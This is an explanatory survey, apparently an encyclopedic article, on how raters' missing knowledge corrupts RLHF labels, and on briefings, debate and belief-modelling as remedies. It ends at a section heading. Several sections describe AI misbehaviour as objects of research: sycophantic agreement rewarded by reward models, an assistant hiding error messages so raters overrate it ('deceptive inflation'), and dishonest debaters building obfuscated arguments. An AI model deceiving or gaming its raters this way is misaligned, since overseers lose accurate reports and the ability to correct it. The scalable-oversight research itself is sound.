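# Briefing human raters on facts they lack before they judge AI outputs

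## How raters' missing knowledge becomes training error

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads one or more outputs and records a label, such as "accurate", "offensive" or "answer A is better". Developers use the labels to train new models and to evaluate finished ones. Few raters are specialists in everything they read. Some lack a fact they need or believe something false, and a model trained on their labels can learn their mistakes. One proposed remedy is a briefing, which is any information a rater receives before labelling to fill a gap in knowledge, whoever wrote it. Briefings might correct raters' mistakes, or they might give control of the labels to whoever writes the briefings.

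### From a label to a trained model

Raters' missing knowledge usually becomes training error through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the AI system against that reward model.

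In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The chatbot writes two answers, and the developer shows both to a rater. Answer A says it doesn't, and explains that the pop comes from gas in the joint fluid. Answer B says the habit wears away cartilage and causes arthritis. The rater heard the cartilage story from her mother and has never had reason to doubt it. She reads both answers twice, marks A as inaccurate, and records B as better.

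Her label joins thousands of others, and the developer uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer by giving each answer a numerical score. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers B to A is σ(r_B − r_A), where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. If 70% of raters pick B, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in B's favour. The data record only which answer raters chose, not why, so a gap caused by raters' missing medical knowledge looks the same as one caused by sound knowledge.

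In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to score well without straying too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the ideal solution to this problem, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of training. Suppose the chatbot originally gave the arthritis myth 20% of the time. With a score gap of 0.85, the share rises to 37% at β = 1, 58% at β = 2 and 88% at β = 4. The chatbot starts out less likely than its raters to endorse the myth and ends up more likely to. Actual training only approximates the formula, and Shapira and colleagues show that the effect nearly vanishes where the original model almost never gives the false answer, since training then has little to reinforce. Where the model does give false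 answers, training can also reward whatever makes them convincing to a mistaken rater.

### Five sources of a bad label

The knuckle label is a belief-driven error, a wrong label that a rater gives because she lacks a relevant fact or believes a false one. Calling a label wrong assumes a ground truth, the answer that a study accepts as correct and scores labels against. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this assumption explicit by covering only outputs whose quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. Four other causes also produce bad labels, and giving raters a paragraph about joints would do little to address any of them.

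Carelessness is the most familiar source of rater error. A rater who knows that knuckle-cracking is harmless may still pick the answer that says it causes arthritis at the end of a long shift, and Casper and colleagues note that paying raters per item gives them a reason to hurry. Raters may also not see everything the AI did. Casper and colleagues describe people who watched flat renderings of a robotic hand and rewarded it for moving into their line of sight to an object, because from that angle the hand seemed to be reaching for the object. Raters can also reason badly from correct facts. A rater can know that arthritis is common whether or not people crack their knuckles, and still conclude from one arthritic uncle that the habit is to blame.

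When a rater's label reflects different values rather than missing knowledge, it may not be an error. A rater might know that A is true and prefer B for its cautious tone. A briefing that changed her label would be persuading her rather than correcting a mistake. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the replies and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, with some asking for sources, some for expert opinion and some for unpopular views.

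In practice, the sources of labelling error are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits this error statistically into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and momentary lapses. Missing expertise counts as a stable tendency. In the paper's illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, while a better-informed colleague twice gets it right. The error can be traced to the annotator only because the colleague's labels differ. If every rater shares the misconception, the error looks like a property of the item, and comparing raters will not expose it.

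Consistency tests do not catch it either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels express no real preference, and propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer at another time or to another wording. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, which suggests that inattentive or indifferent labelling is not always harmless noise. But the knuckle rater would pass these checks, because she will confidently give the same answer next month and to any wording.

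### Why more raters do not remove a shared belief

The usual defence against bad labels is to collect several and take the majority. This works well when raters make mistakes independently. If each of five informed raters has a one-in-five chance of clicking the wrong answer, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time, and a larger panel brings the figure close to zero. But if 70% of the rater population believes the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and labels accordingly, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time. With 101 raters the majority is practically certain to be wrong, because a larger panel only reflects more precisely how common the myth is.

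*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) states that majority voting works when individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows what happens when these conditions fail. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that some shared circumstance has pushed the voters' accuracy below one half, and adding more voters cannot reduce it further. Even when accuracy stays above one half, correlation makes additional voters less useful. At a correlation of 0.1 between voters, the result from a thousand of them is no more precise than the result from about ten independent voters.

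*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) extends this point to reward models. The paper offers a hypothesis about raters under stress, without experiments, but its statistical argument applies equally to beliefs. As labels accumulate, errors scattered evenly around the right answer average out, but errors in the same direction remain in the reward model, even if the raters never influence one another. A misconception held by only a minority of raters does less damage because the true answer still scores higher, though by a smaller margin.

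### Evidence from raters at work

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs at the expense of truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, and had a model write two replies to a user who stated each one. One reply corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong. The other agreed with the user. To make it persuasive, the researchers instructed the model to deceive subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five paid crowd workers compared each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in all, and were told not to look anything up. The workers were not part of the conversation, so they were not simply rewarding flattery of themselves.

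The raters usually chose the truthful reply, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, rated as more likely to be true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. In the hardest group, 45% of the time it scored the reply that agreed with the user above one that corrected the misconception and explained why. Sharma and colleagues then used this reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to deceive. For about three-quarters of the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply still agreed with the user, compared with about a quarter for an ideal selector that always picked a truthful reply when one existed.

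The experiment is weaker evidence of belief-driven error than it looks. Sharma and colleagues recorded what the workers chose but not what they believed beforehand, so there is no way to tell whether a worker already believed the myth or was persuaded by the paragraph defending it. Some of the supposed myths are also debatable. The hardest group includes "learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking" and "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which many informed people would defend, and the researchers acknowledge that some items may be factual. Part of the decline on hard items could therefore come from workers choosing the correct answer.

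*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of similar long answers, with one to three wrong names, numbers or dates planted in one of them, so there was little doubt about which was worse. Excluding ties, which made up 18% of labels, annotators picked the more accurate answer about 77% of the time. Presumably many annotators did not know the correct detail or did not notice the error, since there was no popular myth to mislead them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to assemble better preference data, describes pairs that people without domain expertise could not easily rank. It found that on facts and specialist knowledge, human labelling alone did worse than human labelling with AI help.

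A few real conversations resemble the invented one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked a sample of 50 and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most errors. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and mistook the correct replies for propaganda. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. These are anecdotes, but they show that lacking knowledge can lead users to misjudge responses and that having it can help them find errors.

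Researchers disagree about how far such errors skew whole datasets. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points and raters also favoured truthfulness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted agreement with the user's claim from unwarranted agreement. Across three datasets, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one by net margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on rival chatbots' answers, and slightly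 negative in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. These results are good evidence against a general taste for agreement among raters, but weaker evidence about the effect of false beliefs, because a rater who believes the knuckle myth will favour answer B whether or not the user believes it too.

A rater may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it feels supportive, or because the rater shares the user's misconception, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. A briefing could be expected to correct only self-agreement. When Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt, the agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Nobody has yet measured how much of that comes from raters' beliefs.

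### Ways to brief a rater

Briefing raters is one of several ways to deal with their missing knowledge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, lists others, such as asking raters only easy questions or relying mainly on AI feedback, and proposes modeling what each rater is likely to know. All are part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

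The most direct briefing comes from experts. For example, a rheumatologist writes a paragraph on knuckles, and the rater reads it before comparing two AI answers. This requires an expert for every subject, so much of the research studies briefings from an AI, which can supply evidence, an explanation or just a verdict on any item at little cost. But the AI may be wrong, and it may share the faults of the model being evaluated.

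Debate is meant to get around this by having two AIs, or two people, argue for opposing answers while a less informed judge decides between them. In a consultancy, the judge hears a single adviser argue for one answer, and in most experiments the researchers assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time. In an open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

AISI asks whether people tend to ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically. Under-reliance means failing to use assistance when it is right, and over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than she would have alone.

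Any experiment with briefings therefore needs to test both whether the labels move towards the ground truth and whether a wrong briefing would move them as far. Suppose the rheumatologist's paragraph raises the share of correct labels on the knuckle question from 30% to 80%. If an equally polished paragraph defending the myth would lower a well-informed group from 80% to 30%, the raters are deferring to whatever briefing they are given, and their labels are only as reliable as its author. If the false paragraph would shift them by only a few points, they are evaluating what they read. An experiment that uses only true briefings would show the same 50-point gain in both cases.

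## What theory predicts when raters are informed

How much a true paragraph should change a rater's mind depends on what she already believed and on how she thinks its author came to write it. Economists and computer scientists have studied both, mostly without raters in mind.

### Updating a mistaken belief

Bayes's rule gives how much a briefing should change a rater's belief. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rater in the knuckle-cracking case starts with odds of 1 to 4 that answer A, the true one, is right, a probability of 20%. Her briefing then describes evidence that is nine times as likely to turn up if A is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying her odds by nine gives 9 to 4, or 69%. If she labels whichever answer she thinks more probable, her label changes to the correct one.

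Now suppose she discounts unwelcome evidence and treats a factor of nine as its square root, three. Her odds that A is better rise to 3 to 4, or 43%, so she still records B as better. Her belief in A has more than doubled, but an experimenter who collects only labels would conclude that the briefing did nothing. She would switch her label only if the factor were above 16, whereas a rater who takes evidence at face value would switch at anything above 4.

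Discounting a briefing helps when the briefing is false. A better-informed rater starts at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A and reads a polished defence of the myth. If she takes it at face value and updates by a factor of nine, her odds fall to 4 to 9 (31%) and she switches to the wrong label. If she discounts the factor to three, her odds fall only to 4 to 3 (57%) and she keeps the right label. Discounting reduces both the benefit of true briefings and the harm of false ones, so a rater has to be able to tell them apart to gain from the true ones and still resist the false ones.

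The factor of nine is the probability that the rater would read this paragraph if A were right, divided by the probability that she would read it if A were wrong. If the author would have written something equally convincing in either case, the factor is one, and an ideal reasoner stays at 20% however well written the paragraph is.

### Briefings from an interested party

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes the case where the author has a stake in the reader's decision. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while the court wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

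Without an investigation, the court acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. The prosecutor's best design is an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, or 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of 100 defendants. A flagged defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the court convicts when the odds are even. (If the investigation flagged 29 innocent people instead of 30, the court would convict without that assumption.) So the court convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

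The table compares outcomes per 100 defendants. The last row is an added case in which the court wrongly believes that the prosecutor investigated everything.

| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Complete | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's best design, known to the court | 60 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
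| Flags everyone, but the court thinks it complete | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The prosecutor's evidence raises convictions from none to 60 in every 100 cases, but the court is still right 70% of the time, as it would be with no evidence. Much the same could happen if a company that sells a chatbot also decided which claims fact-checkers look up before raters see its answers. Raters would approve far more answers without judging them any more accurately. Instead of rejecting 30 accurate answers in every 100, they would approve 30 inaccurate ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version of this pattern. When the person deciding takes the action the interested party likes least, she is certain to be right, but when she takes the action it wants, she is typically indifferent between it and another action. By that reasoning, a developer could trust the label "inaccurate" from such raters but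 should treat "accurate" as little more reliable than chance.

The company's gain depends on the rater having to give a verdict. A rater who could report a probability would say 50% for the 60 flagged answers and 0% for the other 40, which averages to her starting estimate of 30%. Collecting probabilities would therefore remove the company's advantage, provided that raters report them honestly and the developer doesn't convert them back into verdicts.

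A briefing doesn't make a rater less accurate on average if she knows how its author selected the evidence, because she can always ignore it and label as she would have without it. She changes her label only when the evidence, given how it was selected, makes another label at least as likely to be right. She will still be wrong in some cases, as the court is about 30 innocent people. A rater who doesn't know how the evidence was selected can do worse with the briefing than without it. The court that mistakes a flag for proof is right only 30% of the time, far less often than if it had heard nothing.

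Sun (2024), in *Misinterpreted Persuasion*, finds a similar divide among readers who sometimes mistake one piece of evidence for another. Readers who allow for their own misreadings are no worse off, and the entire loss from the confusion falls on the interested party. Readers unaware of their misreadings make worse decisions, and the interested party gains because these readers settle for too little information.

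Real advisers don't have to publish everything they find, and *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models this case. Its adviser runs several tests, a number that only the adviser knows, and shows the reader whichever results it likes. Under general conditions the adviser can still do as well as the prosecutor, even though the reader knows that it may be withholding results. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. A rating project could likewise publish, before anyone sees the answers, a rule for which facts its briefings will cover. This would protect raters from being misled like the gullible court, but it wouldn't by itself make them more accurate, since the court that knows the prosecutor's design is still right only 70% of the time.

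### When training selects what raters see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what an AI did. They prove that ordinary RLHF can teach the AI to exploit what raters can't see, even if nobody plans for it to steer them. In their model, a rater forms a belief about what happened from her partial observations, and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. The reward model therefore learns how good the behaviour looks to her, and training maximises that appearance.

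Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can leave error messages visible in the log or suppress them. When the log is silent, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 10 points, a visible failure −8, a hidden failure −12 and an untouched system 0, and that half of all installations fail. Installing openly is then worth 1 point on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth −1. But if the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability p, she values it at −12p, so suppression appears to be worth 5 − 6p on average. When p is below two-thirds, suppression looks better to her than installing openly, and training favours it.

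Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the AI makes raters overestimate it by more on average, and they score it higher. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the AI actually performs worse to stop raters underestimating it. In the paper's second example, the assistant fills the log with needless detail because a suspicious rater would otherwise assume it had skipped a step. Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what raters observe, an AI that looks best without being best must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best AI that doesn't look best.

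A briefing could change the incentive by telling raters how often silent logs conceal failures. In the numbers above, this might push p past two-thirds, and the AI would no longer gain from suppression. But a briefing that made raters too suspicious would encourage the needless detail, so a general warning to distrust the AI is a poor substitute for accurate figures. If a rater knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, the gap between appearance and value would vanish, for much the same reason that a court loses nothing on average if it knows how the prosecutor investigates.

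### Correcting the label instead of the rater

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could leave her uninformed and correct for her error afterwards. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training did not produce the best behaviour in any of them. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of labels would have been enough to learn that the rater would value the two differently.

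In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) extend the idea to people who can see everything but lack the competence to assess it, which covers belief-driven error. They treat a rater's score as a sum over the output's features, multiplying how strong she believes each feature is by how much she values it. In a made-up example, the features are accuracy and friendliness. The knuckle rater gives A 1 point because she thinks it is friendly but inaccurate, and gives B 6 because she thinks it is friendly and accurate. A developer who knows those beliefs can work out that she values friendliness at 1 point and accuracy at 5. In fact A is accurate and B is not, so applying her values to the true features gives A 6 points and B 1, which means her wrong label still contained correct information about what she wanted.

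The inference fails if the features always vary together in her beliefs. If every answer she thought accurate had also seemed friendly to her, and every inaccurate one unfriendly, the developer couldn't have told which quality she was rewarding. Lang and Forré give the exact condition under which this ambiguity disappears. It is met when the rater's beliefs across all the items she labels vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They acknowledge that nobody can write down a real person's beliefs in such detail, and propose adapting large general-purpose AI models to represent them. Their paper is purely theoretical, so how well this would work remains open.

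Someone still has to know that A is the accurate answer, or the developer has nothing to apply the rater's values to. That still requires the rheumatologist who would have written the briefing, or an AI that can stand in for her. Whoever specifies the rater's beliefs also gains a power over the outcome that a briefing's author doesn't have, because the rater can read and reject a briefing but never sees how her label is reinterpreted. A mistaken belief model could therefore "correct" a label that reflected the rater's values, and she would have no chance to object.

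### Informants with opposing interests

Another way to counter a one-sided briefing is to add a briefer with opposing interests, as a defence lawyer opposes a prosecutor. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out the relevant facts, assuming that parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it. They found that a well-informed and suitably suspicious decision-maker may not need competition, and that competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed one. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, which is the case that matters for raters. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the central result, which is that if some party wants the truth known whatever it is, the only equilibrium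 is full disclosure.

Debate between AIs is designed to meet that condition, because one debater always gains from showing which answer is right. Consultancy fails it completely when the adviser is assigned to argue for the wrong answer.

Competition doesn't guarantee that the competitors will reveal what they know, as Gentzkow and Kamenica show with an example of two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can reveal the truth about its own drug or stay silent. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of consumers, and if both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does,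 and consumers learn nothing. If each company could also test the other's drug, full disclosure would become an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a requirement that any one party be able to supply as much information as all of them together. A debater therefore has to be free and able to attack its opponent's answer, and two AIs with the same blind spot wouldn't meet that requirement.

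Their results also require that producing evidence takes no effort or expense, that no party can drown out the others with useless messages, and that all parties speak at the same time. When parties take turns, as debaters usually do, one may hold back a useful fact because it fears what the others would reveal in response.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 to keep the judge's task small. The debaters break a large question into narrower ones until they reach one the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a long piece of software. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the calculation step by step, the second disputes a single step that relies on an outside library, and the dispute narrows to which version of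 the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited time can settle questions far too complex to work through alone, provided the debaters have unlimited ability.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the method can succeed only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. There is some sign of this advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

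### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited ability, which a dishonest debater can exploit. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report from trials with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that standard tests show to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any prime factors picks a suitable size X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and can only insist that there is an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can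 say exactly the same about the honest side's proof.

In this case an honest debater might respond that factoring is known to be much harder than testing for primes, so a failure to find the flaw proves little. Barnes and Christiano found no similar response that worked for the physics questions in their trials, which were about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They describe a method of obfuscation that needs no special insight. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the assigned answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. After enough rounds the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to prove almost anything.

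To a judge, a long honest argument looks much like a flawed one. If she is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and her doubts are independent, she should give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being sound. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side, and thought this was probably unreasonable.

The difficulty applies to briefings of every kind, not just to debate. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could verify at every step. For example, some of what a rheumatologist knows comes from years of seeing patients. A briefing can report her conclusion, but the rater has to take it on trust.

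Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial remedy. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and a second, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the estimator can give low probabilities to many sub-claims and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong, so the argument fails. Some correct arguments fail as well. The prover can reliably win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims. The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and three of the paper's authors found and repaired the error.

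Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) quantify this delicacy in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose that a claim holds if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it, and an AI says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the AI must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supporting, so an opponent who picks one of those at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misreported paper. But if the AI says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, an AI that relies on an argument this delicate loses at once. They also prove that no debate procedure can do better on such problems if it can only access human judgment by asking people questions. A true conclusion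 that depends on a long chain of reasoning may therefore fail in a debate that a finding based on many separate studies would easily survive.

### Judges who are wrong about some questions

All these procedures end with a person answering a narrow question, and the theorems assume that answer is correct. If judges believe that popping a joint wears away its cartilage, a debater defending the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis can win by steering the debate to that point. The debate would then reproduce the judges' misconception even if it were run perfectly.

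Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes making debate tolerate some errors of this kind. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and overwrite the human answers to them. If Alice still wins, her argument didn't depend on any one set of human judgments that small, including the set that people get wrong. Irving sets aside errors whose location is already known and hopes to deal with them by other means. Briefings are an obvious candidate, since writing one requires knowing the misconception.

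People's error rate depends on which questions they are asked. They might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but Irving warns that trained debaters could concentrate on strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. To stop Bob from overwriting too much, Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, asking the copy which of a random sample of questions it would overwrite, and resetting it after each reply. Bob would then have to work out much of his strategy in advance, which Irving concedes could be very hard.

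In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth. Irving suggested that in some cases teams of experts with more time could produce better answers, and the developer could measure ordinary judges against those. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little, which Irving admitted was not an amazing option. The developer would then learn how much error the system can guard against while still producing useful work, but not how much error people make.

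Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's overwriting, because the human answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of the total. Suppose ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite the answers to 100 of every 10,000 questions. If only 40 of those 10,000 concern joints, he can overwrite all 40, and Alice can no longer use human judgments about joints to show that knuckle-cracking is harmless. Irving didn't address this objection in his reply. It seems especially serious for belief-driven errors, since misconceptions cluster by subject.

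Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar tolerance to do without the second debater. They doubt that two AIs will be equally capable, or that one of them will be truthful. If a result would stand even with up to 5% of the human judgments behind it wrong, a single AI would have to misreport more than 5% of those judgments to pass off a false result. Sixty random checks would miss every misreport less than 5% of the time. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the human effort further by returning the AI to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers. In their test, an image classifier stood in for the human, and about 76 queries were typically enough to check calculations that used up to 67 million of its answers.

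Such checks can catch an AI that misreports what people think, but they can't reveal that people are mistaken. Chen and colleagues suggest building in tolerance by rewording questions or taking the majority view of several people, but neither corrects a belief that those people share. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people who carry out a check incorrectly, but its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person gets the check wrong. Anyone applying the method must supply both rates for their own case. If raters share a misconception, their error rate could be close to 100% on the very questions where they need help.

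## Experiments in which researchers tell raters the missing facts

Researchers have briefed raters on the dialect of a tweet, the quality of a decision in a game, the abilities of a self-driving car and the outcome of a chatbot's advice. The labels usually changed, but only some of the experiments had a ground truth for checking whether they became more accurate.

### Telling raters who wrote a tweet

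Outsiders may mistake ordinary expressions in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans, for abuse. Perspective, an Alphabet tool that scores text for toxicity, gave "I saw him yesterday" 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined whether such scores stem from the labels that crowd workers give to training data. In two widely used collections of tweets, features of the dialect correlated with the labels "offensive" (0.42) and "abusive" (0.35). A classifier trained on one collection added to whatever bias the labels already contained. Among tweets that crowd workers had judged inoffensive, it flagged 46% of those in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

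Sap and colleagues then tested whether workers would label tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They recruited three groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected five labels from each group for each of 1,351 tweets. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweets. Another 143 also saw which dialect an AI system had detected, and 81 saw the author's likely race, which the system inferred from the dialect. Workers shown a prediction could tick a box if it seemed wrong. All three groups rated whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, and the researchers scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The table gives the results for tweets in African American English.

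| What workers saw | "Yes", could offend anyone | Mean score | "Yes", offends me | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Telling workers either the dialect or the race lowered the "offensive to anyone" score by a fifth. When workers rated whether they themselves were offended, the drop was statistically significant only in the group told the race.

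### Whether the new labels were more accurate

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, take this experiment to show that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. The experiment supports that claim, since workers gave the same tweets different labels depending on what they knew. It doesn't show that the briefed workers' labels were more accurate, because Sap and colleagues had no independent ground truth to score them against. Workers could defensibly answer that a tweet containing a slur could offend someone, whatever its dialect. The sample also deliberately included tweets that earlier workers had labelled hateful or abusive, and the reported averages don't separate those from the harmless ones. If the briefing made workers more lenient about everything written in the dialect, they would have excused real abuse along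 with harmless slang.

Besides a fact about dialect, the briefing included the statement that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", "are considered harmless" in African American English, which comes close to dictating the label. The race group's instructions also included labeled examples, such as a Black author's "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", marked as not toxic. The instructions warned that workers whose responses differed greatly from what the researchers were looking for might face a limit on future tasks. Workers could therefore have given the answers the researchers seemed to want without changing their minds. Sap and colleagues raise a related worry, that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced; about three-quarters of the workers were White.

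The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by also attaching the African American English notice to tweets in other dialects. If workers had excused those tweets just as readily, deference or politeness would explain the result better than knowledge.

The author's identity isn't always the fact raters need, either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, raters relied heavily on the author's assumed identity for some slurs, but for the n-word they gave more weight to whether the tweet seemed derogatory. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, call background information about speakers "a double-edged sword", because it can explain a seemingly offensive term or trigger a rater's prejudice. Later work by Sap, summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, gives some support to the concern about prejudice, as raters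 who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Some raters could therefore have become harsher even though the average fell by 0.11.

### Giving the same fact to an AI annotator

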